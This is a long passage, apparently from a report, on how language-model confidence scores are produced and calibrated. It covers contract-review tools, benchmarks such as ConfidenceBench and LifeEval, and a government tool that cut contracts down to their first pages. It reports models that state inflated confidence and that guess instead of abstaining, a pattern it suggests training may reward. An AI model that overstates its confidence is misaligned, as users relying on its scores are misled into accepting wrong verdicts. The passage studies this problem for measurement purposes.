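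Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that the standard practice of measuring calibration against majority answers can be badly misleading. They used a dataset in which 100 people judged, for each pair of sentences, whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then imagined an ideal predictor that reports the exact share of votes for each answer. Measured against the majority answers, this predictor had an ECE of 0.25, while an ordinary language model that matched the majority only 74% of the time had an ECE of 0.14. The ideal predictor scored worse because its top answer always matched the majority while its confidence stayed below 1. The dataset's creators had chosen sentence pairs on which people were already divided, so the effect would be smaller in most collections, but the contradiction doesn't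 depend on that choice.

Adjusting scores to fit majority answers can also make them less useful to someone who will consult a single expert. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial dataset in which annotators agreed unanimously on two groups of points and split 70 to 30 on a third. They trained a classifier on the majority labels and then applied a standard correction to its scores. The correction lowered the ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators. In a test with real votes on sentence pairs, one model's calibration error against randomly drawn labels was 10.55% after a correction based on majority answers and 3.22% after one based on the full distribution of votes.

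Baan and colleagues conclude that ECE is the wrong measure where people inherently disagree, and propose comparing the scores with the distribution of votes for each item. Tao and colleagues keep ECE but change the reference to a randomly drawn expert, which they argue matches what a user meets in practice. The better choice seems to depend on how the verdict will be used. If one lawyer will review each contract, the chance that this lawyer agrees is useful to know and can help plan the workload. A company about to cancel a contract needs to know whether the cancellation would hold up in court, and a score calibrated to lawyers' opinions could mislead it if the lawyers share a mistaken view of the law.

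## How scores are produced and how well calibrated they are

A tool that answers "Yes, on 60 days' notice" for the supply contract can score that verdict in several ways. It can use the probabilities that the language model computed while writing the answer, or prompt the model to state a number. It can also run the question again and count matching answers, or have another model grade the verdict. Reusing the number that ranked the retrieved passages takes the least extra computation. A user who sees "0.88" can't tell which method produced it, and the methods miss different errors.

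### Token probability

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the tool wants a one-word answer, the logits are 3 for YES and 1 for NO, and the software ignores all other tokens. Then

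P(YES) = e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹) = 20.09 ÷ (20.09 + 2.72) = 0.88

Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 10 and 8 would also give 0.88.

Ignoring the other tokens can hide how much probability they have. Across the whole vocabulary, YES might have a probability of 0.44 and NO 0.06, with the remaining 0.50 on words that open a different kind of answer, such as "It depends". Dividing 0.44 by the 0.50 that YES and NO share also gives 0.88. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. The probability of a given meaning is also split between different wordings, such as "60 days" and "sixty days".

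A token probability measures how strongly the model favours one continuation of the text it has received. If retrieval left out the amendment on page 38, a high probability for YES may be reasonable, because YES is the right answer based on the passages the model received. The score then gives no sign that the answer is wrong for the full document.

Written reasoning makes token probabilities unreliable as a measure of confidence in a different way. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to reason step by step on most of their question sets. They had planned to compare token probabilities with the confidence levels that the models wrote, but the reasoning undermined the comparison. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is very likely to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound,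 so its probability mostly reflects consistency with the previous sentence. They still reported a comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama models, in which the token probabilities tended to be higher than the written confidence levels and were often slightly worse calibrated.

Many tools don't have the choice. Most deployed models do not expose token probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

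### Stated confidence

A tool without access to token probabilities can prompt the model for a confidence score. The ConfidenceBench prompt, for example, requests a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice answer and defines 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. The model generates this number like any other text, so it outputs "90" when "90" is a likely continuation. Nothing in the procedure ties the number to how often such answers are right.

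Models also round their confidence scores, as people do. On one question set, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidence levels from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the share was 61.1%. If every score is a multiple of 0.05, thresholds of 0.91 and 0.95 select the same verdicts.

The wording of the request also affects the score. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA, and later dropped one question with a disputed answer. Each model gave a confidence level with its answer. In a second request, the researchers kept the answer fixed and asked for the probability that it was true. DeepSeek Flash was right 90.9% of the time, but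 its scores in the second request averaged 77.6%.

They then repeated the second request in two other wordings, one of which asked for the probability of being wrong. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. At those rates, rephrasing the prompt would change a company's decision to check or accept 400 to 900 of 10,000 contracts.

Stated confidence can in principle reflect more than a token probability does, such as a faint scan or an ambiguous question. But the model relies on the same training and passages to write the number as it does to write the answer. If neither contains any sign of the missing amendment, the stated confidence won't account for it.

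### Sampling agreement

Software usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Sampling agreement is the share of runs that give the same verdict. If eight of ten runs give "yes", the score for "yes" is 0.8. This works with any model, but ten runs cost roughly ten times as much as one. The software also has to identify which answers match, which is easy for "yes" and "no" but harder for summaries of a clause.

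Agreement measures how stable a verdict is when the random choices change. Suppose a tool is right on 80% of contracts. If its errors were random and independent across runs, the chance that ten runs all gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Suppose instead that the errors come from amendments that retrieval missed in 20% of the contracts. On those contracts, all ten runs read the same incomplete passages and answer "yes", so one contract in five has an agreement of 1.0 and a wrong verdict.

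Mistaken knowledge from training has the same effect. Meyer and colleagues ran each quiz question three more times and counted the answers that matched the original. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight had unanimous support, including a wrong answer about the origin of the ambulance. The results for all three kinds of score were:

| Model | Source of the score | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
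|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Number written with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Number from a second request | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement with three more runs | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Number written with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Number from a second request | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
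| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement with three more runs | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

Agreement between runs was the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones for both models. With three extra runs, it can take only four values, which probably explains part of this weakness. The figures are imprecise because there were only 17 errors in total. Averaging agreement and the confidence score written alongside the answer did not reliably help.

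A larger test suggests that errors rarely behave like random slips. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 quiz questions ten times each on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. All ten answers were correct for 48.2% of the questions and all ten were wrong for 36.5%, so only about 15% had a mix of right and wrong answers. Ten wrong answers may still differ from one another, in which case agreement would be low, as it should be. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a score that counts how many of the ten answers are correct, but computing that score requires the answer key.

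### A second model that scores the verdict

A tool can also send the question, the material and the verdict to another model and ask whether the verdict is right. In Anthropic's code review plugin, for example, agents running on Haiku score other agents' findings. The score reflects the second model's assessment, which can have its own errors. A second model can catch the first model's misreading of a clause. But if both models receive the same passages, neither sees an amendment missing from them, and models trained on similar text may share a misconception.

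Meyer and colleagues tried this arrangement on 100 claims that DeepSeek Flash had written about 20 people. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each claim with the start of the person's Wikipedia article, up to 30,000 characters, and labelled 20 claims as contradicted. When the researchers read those 20, they changed 15 to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". They report this check only for the claims labelled as contradicted, so the test gives no reliable count of the false claims that Sonnet passed.

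Models seem to judge answers better when they are given the correct ones. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to mark short factual answers against known correct answers. Its marks agreed substantially with those of human markers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Smaller models often made mistakes when marking their own answers. A review tool has no correct answers to check against for a new contract, so its second model has a harder task than GPT-4o-mini had.

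HaluEval, one of the question sets used by Michael and colleagues, comes closer to this harder job. The models received a short passage, a question and a ready-made answer, and had to state the probability that the answer was correct. Half of the answers in the full set are deliberately false, and 52% of those in the part that Michael and colleagues analysed were true. The models' average confidence was above 52%, so they overestimated how often the supplied answers were correct. A judge with this tendency would approve too many of the verdicts it is supposed to check.

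### Retrieval similarity

Retrieval software commonly represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers and compares them by cosine similarity. This is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths in the geometric sense. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. A high value means roughly that the passage and the question are about the same subject, so a value of 0.96 is not a 96% chance that anything is right.

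Similarity is a flawed substitute for confidence because the software computes it before the model answers. The score is the same whether the verdict is "yes" or "no", even though one of those verdicts must be wrong. Similarity also does not reliably distinguish "Either party may terminate on 60 days' notice" from "Neither party may terminate on 60 days' notice", which share nearly all their words. A close match with the termination clause gives no information about an amendment elsewhere that uses different words. However, a low score for the best-matching passage can be a useful warning that the contract may not deal with the question.

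### How a model arrives at a stated number

Stated confidence is the easiest score to add to a tool, since it needs only a sentence in the prompt, but it isn't obvious what the model bases the number on. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind investigated whether a model works out its confidence while it produces the answer or only when the prompt asks for it. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect and change.

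A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token of a text and uses them in its calculations at later tokens. In the experiments, the text contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence level. The activations at the line break can't depend on the request, because the model computes them only from the text up to that point. The researchers took these activations from a question where the model stated low confidence and inserted them at the line break after a question where it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised it, and swaps at the next token had no such effect.

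They also blocked links between parts of the text. With a short prompt, blocking the link from the number's position back to the question and answer changed about 10% of the numbers, no more than a control did. Blocking the link to the line break changed about 21%. The researchers conclude that the model forms an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieves it when prompted for a number. With a longer prompt, blocking the link to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travels through the many tokens in between.

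This assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence and token probability can therefore disagree about the same verdict. Stated confidence had a slightly lower AUROC (0.71) than the average token probability of the answer (0.75).

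In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the written confidence score barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Cacioli found that the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of quiz questions but answered only 57.2% correctly, and that the score's AUROC was 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible first tokens reached 0.701, and a simple classifier trained on the activations reached 0.805. The model's internal calculations therefore contained much more information about correctness than its written score did. Cacioli cites Zhao and colleagues (2026), who identified circuits that inflate stated confidence on wrong answers.

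Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, while Cacioli calls it a readout failure. Both descriptions can be true, since the first concerns what the number depends on and the second concerns how much information is lost before the model states it. The experiments used open models that are small by commercial standards. Kumaran and colleagues mostly told the model to answer without written reasoning, but they found a broadly similar pattern in one reasoning model, Magistral Small. Outside researchers can't perform the same operations on closed commercial models, so it remains uncertain whether those models work the same way.

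### Why training can distort confidence

The stage in which a language model learns to predict text is called pretraining. For each token, training imposes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a certain word comes next in a share q of similar cases, the average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and this is smallest when p = q. Like the Brier score, the penalty is a proper scoring rule, so pretraining pushes the probabilities towards calibration. The calibration concerns text, though. If most documents repeat a myth, a well-calibrated prediction of the next word will repeat it too.

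Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining naturally produces some false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because such facts follow no pattern a model could learn. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but they argue that later training and testing discourage that answer.

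Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance q of being right, answering earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore pays whenever q is above zero, even for a birthday picked out of the air. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. The average gain from answering is then

q − (1 − q)k

which is positive only if q/(1 − q) is greater than k. If the test sets k = t/(1 − t) for some confidence level t, the condition becomes q/(1 − q) > t/(1 − t), which is the same as q > t. Answering now pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

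For the company with the supply contracts, a lawyer's check is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 8%, so the tool should answer only when its confidence is above t = 0.92. By the same formula, accepting a wrong verdict costs the company 11.5 times as much as accepting a correct one saves.

Ordinary tests favour models that guess over models that abstain. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 700 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the other 300, while the other guesses and gets 60 of them right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for errors, the guessing model scores 760 and the abstaining model 700, despite the guessing model's 240 errors. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the guessing model would score 40 and the abstaining model would still score 700. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for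 "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose that test instructions state the confidence level and the penalty for errors.

This is a convincing explanation of why models guess, but it explains less about why they report high confidence in their guesses. A test that counts only correct answers doesn't score stated confidence, so a model could guess and honestly write "20%" without losing a point. Such a test doesn't reward a model for inflating the number or for getting it right, so the inflation must have another cause. One candidate is training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound confident, this training may teach models to report more confidence.

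The best-known evidence that later training disturbs calibration comes from charts OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs. The charts cover the token probabilities of a model that is now several generations old, so they don't show how a current model's stated confidence behaves.

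Recent models still differ in how often they abstain rather than guess. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is lower by less than the margin of error. A buyer whose errors cost 11.5 times what a correct answer saves might well prefer the older model because it gives fewer incorrect answers. The comparison is about how often the models answer, so it doesn't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

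### What ConfidenceBench found

Tests of stated confidence have given mixed results. ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, deliberately includes questions that models should be unsure about. Fifty of its 200 questions require picturing a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The other three groups of 50 require exact calculation, recall of a particular word in a well-known book, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put every question to each of the 15 models three times and averaged the results.

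Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the researchers' baseline, which is to guess at random among four options and always report 25% confidence. Such guesses are right a quarter of the time, so the baseline's Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

That sounds damning, but the baseline is a peculiar one, because a random guesser with a confidence of 25% makes many errors and admits to all of them. The last column gives a more useful baseline, the uncertainty term of the Brier score, which is what a model would get by always reporting its own average accuracy:

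| Model or person | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always reporting average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

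Claude Opus 4.1 is among the five models below the random guesser, but its confidence scores still did better than a constant score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores did about as well as a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores did much worse than assuming 55% every time. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's scores were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores are weak evidence for this, because the top two are equal after rounding and varied by about 0.01 between runs. The ECE is stronger evidence, and the table also shows that Claude Opus 4.6's confidence scores improved on a constant score by about twice as much as Gemini's. The human volunteer had the lowest ECE, but also had internet access and one minute per question, so this result is only loosely comparable with the models' results.

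More computation helped up to a point. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Newer models weren't always better, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. Some models declined to answer, mostly when a question asked for a word from a copyrighted book. The researchers counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a few of the scores partly reflect copyright policy.

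Meyer and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.048 for Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5 on ordinary quiz questions. That is half the 0.096 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ConfidenceBench, but the quiz questions were much easier, and difficulty has a large effect on calibration.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Michael and colleagues measured that effect in May 2026 with a test called LifeEval. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables, so they could compare each stated probability with the real one instead of with a single right or wrong outcome. They could also change the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

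When a guess had to be within one year to count as correct, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability of being correct was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, as their confidence rose by only 46 percentage points while the real probability rose by 82. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. A common explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and therefore responds too little to changes in difficulty.

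The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, did worst. Its confidence averaged 79.8%, but its guesses had a 53.0% chance of being right. Across all six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Even the strongest of the eleven, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025, so the size of these gaps may be out of date.

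The researchers also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut one set of logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They dropped 54 replies containing hedges such as "maybe" because they had no rule for scoring them. A contract reviewer would probably want to see those replies.

The hard-easy effect is a problem for a company that uses a threshold. A score that responds too little to difficulty will be too high on the contracts with the most complicated amendments, where a lawyer's check is most valuable.

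### From quiz questions to contract review

Most of these questions test what a model remembers, whereas a model in a review tool judges material it is given. Michael and colleagues also used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, in which the answer depends on a passage. Nearly all the models were underconfident on these questions, but they tended to be overconfident on HaluEval, where they judged an answer that someone else had supplied. Extracting a notice period resembles the reading test, and checking another model's finding resembles HaluEval, so a buyer can't assume even that the scores will err in the same direction in both uses.

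The format of the verdict also changes the results. In 2025, Chhikara asked GPT-4o factual questions, first without options and then with the correct answer among four. The ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, while accuracy rose from 35% to 73%. If the model was overconfident at nearly every level, as the charts suggest, its average confidence was about 80% without options and 77% with them. On that reading, the ECE fell mostly because the model got more answers right, which would make the result weak evidence that a tool restricted to "yes" and "no" would have trustworthy scores. In a contract review, the right answer may also be missing from the options, for example if the right to terminate depends on a separate agreement.

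Errors in the reference answers can make a model look overconfident on quizzes too. When Meyer and colleagues first compared DeepSeek Flash's quiz answers with the official list, the model appeared to be right 86% of the time. Its measured accuracy rose to 90.9% after they read every supposed error and dropped the disputed question. In one case, the official answer was that the tennis player Jimmy Connors had won ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight.

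The same team's test on biographies is closer to a review of a long document, because the model attached a confidence level to every claim it wrote. After the hand check, 83 claims had support in the Wikipedia articles and five contradicted them. Confidence averaged 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.884. The scores ranked the claims quite well, although any estimate based on only five false claims is uncertain. A threshold of 0.8 would still have been below the average score of the false claims.

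## Missing evidence

A tool that never received the amendment on page 38 of the supply contract can still return "Yes, on 60 days' notice" with a score of 0.95. How much a user should discount that score depends on why the page is missing and how much of the contract the tool covered, which a single number can't show.

### Five reasons for a gap

Evidence may not exist, or nobody may have supplied it. The software may have cut it off or failed to read it, or retrieval may have passed it over. The remedies differ:

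| Reason | In the supply contract | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It does not exist | The parties never agreed on early termination | Nothing, because the silence is the answer |
| Nobody supplied it | The amendment is in a separate file on someone's laptop | Asking the people who manage the contract |
| The software cut it off | The tool passed only the first ten pages to the model | Processing the remaining pages |
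| The software could not read it | Page 38 is a faint scan and text extraction returned nothing | A better scan, or a person |
| Retrieval passed it over | The amendment shares few words with the question | A different search, or a full read |

The model usually can't distinguish these cases because in each one it receives a text without an amendment. The software around the model often has the information to do so. It can count the pages in the file and the characters it passed on, and some products score every word they transcribe. A tool could therefore report "read 10 of 40 pages" without using the model. A file that was never uploaded is harder to detect, although a phrase such as "as amended on 3 March" may point to it.

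### Probability and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence about it. Probability depends on the balance of evidence for and against the claim, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence adds weight even when it lowers the probability or leaves it unchanged.

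Suppose two lawyers both put the chance that the customer can leave early at 50%. One has read all forty pages and found a clause that a court could interpret either way, while the other hasn't opened the file. With the costs used earlier, $4 for a check and $50 for an uncaught error, the second lawyer should read the contract, because deciding now would cost $25 on average and reading will probably settle the matter. A second reading would cost the first lawyer another $4 and leave the estimate at 50%.

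The difference in weight shows in how far new evidence would move the number. Suppose two people are estimating how common a clause is. One has found it in 1 of 2 contracts, and the other in 100 of 200. If the next three contracts all contain the clause, the first person's estimate rises from 50% to 80% (4 of 5), while the second person's rises only to 50.7% (103 of 203).

Calibration doesn't show whether a score reflects ambiguous evidence or missing evidence. A tool might give a score of 0.5 to 100 contracts that it read in full and found ambiguous, and the same score to 100 that it couldn't open. If half the verdicts in each group are correct, the score is perfectly calibrated for both. But the company should have a senior lawyer review the first group and have the second group scanned again.

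### When finding nothing supports a negative verdict

A tool often has to report that something is absent, such as a clause, a bug or a conflict of interest. The evidence is then a search that found nothing, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it were there.

Suppose 40% of a company's contracts contain a certain clause and the tool never reports a clause that isn't there. If s is the chance that the tool finds a clause that is there, Bayes' rule gives

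P(absent, given that the tool found nothing) = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − s))

| What the tool read | s | Probability that the clause is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.600 |
| Half the pages, detecting 95% of the clauses there | 0.475 | 0.741 |
| Half the pages, perfectly | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| All pages, detecting 95% of the clauses | 0.95 | 0.968 |
| All pages, perfectly | 1 | 1.000 |

The rows for half the pages assume that the clause is equally likely to be in either half. Their values are much lower because finding nothing in half the pages is weaker evidence that the clause is absent. Before any reading, the odds that it is absent are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Finding nothing in a full read is 20 times as likely if the clause is absent as if it is present, so the odds rise to 30. Finding nothing in a perfect read of half the pages is only twice as likely, so the odds rise to 3.

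An "absent" verdict gets too high a score when a tool reads half the pages but scores the verdict as if it had read them all. Suppose 400 of 1,000 contracts contain a clause, and the tool reads half of each contract and detects 95% of the clauses in the pages it reads. It finds 190 clauses and returns "absent" for the other 810 contracts. It gives each of these verdicts a score of 0.968, so the company expects about 26 errors, but there are 210. Given its costs, the company skips checks on scores above 0.92, so it accepts all 810 verdicts and loses $10,500 to errors. Checking all 810 would have cost $3,240.

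Finding nothing in the first half of a contract is weaker evidence of absence if the clause tends to appear late. If 80% of the clauses were in the second half, a perfect read of the first half would find only 20% of them. If it found nothing, the probability that the clause is absent would be 0.652, only slightly higher than before the read. The same formula applies to retrieval. If retrieval passes on the right passage for 80% of the contracts that contain the clause, and the model detects the clause in 95% of those passages, then s is 0.76 and the probability of absence is 0.862 when the model finds nothing.

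Positive verdicts are less likely to be overturned by missing evidence than negative ones, because a clause found on page 4 is there whatever the other pages contain. In the supply contract, though, the verdict that the customer can leave early also assumes that nothing later removes that right.

### How aiR Review records unreadable documents

Some tools flag documents they can't score. aiR Review gives them the error code −1 and a message stating the reason, such as text that is empty, too short or too long. Relativity tells users not to retry documents with these text problems because the same error will always recur, but a communication fault may clear on a second run. Using −1 is a good design because users are unlikely to mistake it for a judgement about relevance.

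Users can still overlook these errors because Relativity doesn't charge for documents with errors or include them in a customer's total document count. If a legal team submits 50,000 documents and 1,500 are photographs without text, a report that 20% of the analysed documents are relevant covers only the other 48,500. The team has to remember that the photographs haven't been assessed.

The score of 0 is less clear. It used to mean only junk, so a team could pull out all the zeros and look for bad scans. In April 2026, Relativity extended it to highly irrelevant documents. A garbled scan of an important amendment can now get the same score as a staff party invitation that the tool read without difficulty, even though the tool has strong evidence about the invitation and almost none about the scan.

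The product also generates a short topic for each document, and for minimal or unintelligible text that topic is "Poor Quality Content". A team could search for documents that scored zero and have this topic, then rescan them. Customers in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands have to opt in to these summaries first. Relativity's list of errors has no entry for partly legible documents, so a contract with 39 clean pages and one blank page would presumably get an ordinary score.

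### Contracts judged from their first pages

In March 2025, a tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a cut-off like this. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, wrote the tool to find contracts that the VA could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in June that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation.

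The program passed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to a language model. ProPublica showed the code to experts, who pointed out that OpenAI had models that accepted more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract. At 500 words to a page, the model would have received the first five pages of the forty-page supply contract, well short of the amendment.

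The program first prompted the model to extract details such as the vendor and the value, and to write "Not found" for anything missing. It then sent the same opening text again and asked whether the contract was munchable. For one contract, the first step returned "not found" in every field, and the second still returned "munchable". The model's reason began, "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who can't move themselves. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of the article that includes the wording of the prompt, shows that Lavingia had told the model to spare the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but that instruction couldn't help when the text didn't reveal what the contract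 was for.

In the formula, s was close to zero, because the opening pages of a contract contain only sparse summary information. A vital contract is nearly as likely as a useless one to have no mention of patient care there. Under the prompt, that absence counted as a reason to cancel. The prompt also marked contracts on diversity programmes for cancellation, but the model had to find evidence of such a programme before flagging a contract, and it flagged very few. Procurement experts told ProPublica that such information was very unlikely to appear in the first few pages. The missing information therefore led to too many flags under the first rule, where the default was to cancel, and perhaps too few under the second, where the default was to keep the contract.

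The tool does not appear to have shown any confidence indicator. The published parts of the prompt include requests for contract details and a label, but not for a score. In *DOGE Days*, Lavingia describes a plan to compile the flagged contracts into a spreadsheet for easy review, and he told ProPublica that he put the munchable contracts at the top and the others below. In a list like that, a reviewer can't distinguish a verdict based on no information from any other without reading the reason or opening the contract. A confidence score might not have helped much, since a model that treats missing information as evidence could also report high confidence. A column counting the fields marked "not found" would have shown at once how little information the ceiling-lift verdict was based on.

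The program's effect on patients is harder to establish. ProPublica found that the VA had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review, and the VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, so the cancellations can't simply be attributed to the model.

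### Removing the right answer

Researchers can create gaps on purpose and see whether a model abstains. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They removed the correct option from each and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. Five models each chose an option and stated their confidence:

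| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence | Wrong with confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 0.871 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15.6% | 0.970 | 82.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 0.998 | 76.0% |

Each question still had four options, so picking at random would have produced "insufficient information" 25% of the time. Three of the five models chose it less often. GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its stated confidence was lower. A user who accepted every answer above 0.8 would have accepted 93 wrong answers from GPT-5 and 214 from GPT-4o. GPT-5's confidence had averaged 0.809 on the original questions, so the missing option did lower it, but it was still far too high for an accuracy of 19.2%.

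The published rates for LLaMA-3 are inconsistent. The test was designed so that any answer other than "insufficient information" was wrong, so the rates of correct answers and errors should total 100%, but the paper gives 15.6% and 79.8%. It also reports confident errors in 82.8% of cases, which is higher than its rate for all errors. An error rate of 84.4% would be consistent with the other two figures, so 79.8% is probably the mistake.

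A larger problem is that the test removes an answer option but leaves the description of the patient intact. If a question describes a textbook case of appendicitis and "appendicitis" is no longer on the list, a doctor still has enough information to make the diagnosis and would want to choose "none of these". "Insufficient information" is arguably false. Choosing the closest remaining option with reduced confidence is defensible, and GPT-5's figures look a little like that. In contract review, the experiment resembles a form that has no box for the right answer, whereas with the lost amendment the facts themselves are missing.

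The same team also kept the options unchanged and added warnings to the question. The strongest warning said that the information might be insufficient for a certain diagnosis. Confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's mean, for example, fell from 0.909 without a warning to 0.895 with the strongest one. The warnings removed no facts and the models' accuracy stayed about the same, so good calibration did not require lower scores, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues count the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty. GPT-5's confidence was already close to its accuracy, so lowering it would have made the model less calibrated.

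### Removing the facts

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests a situation closer to a missing page. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Three of the datasets contain maths and science problems with the introduction deleted, leaving only the question. Others contain false premises, outdated facts or vague requests. In one example, a dog's owner gives the prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose, but never mentions the dog's weight.

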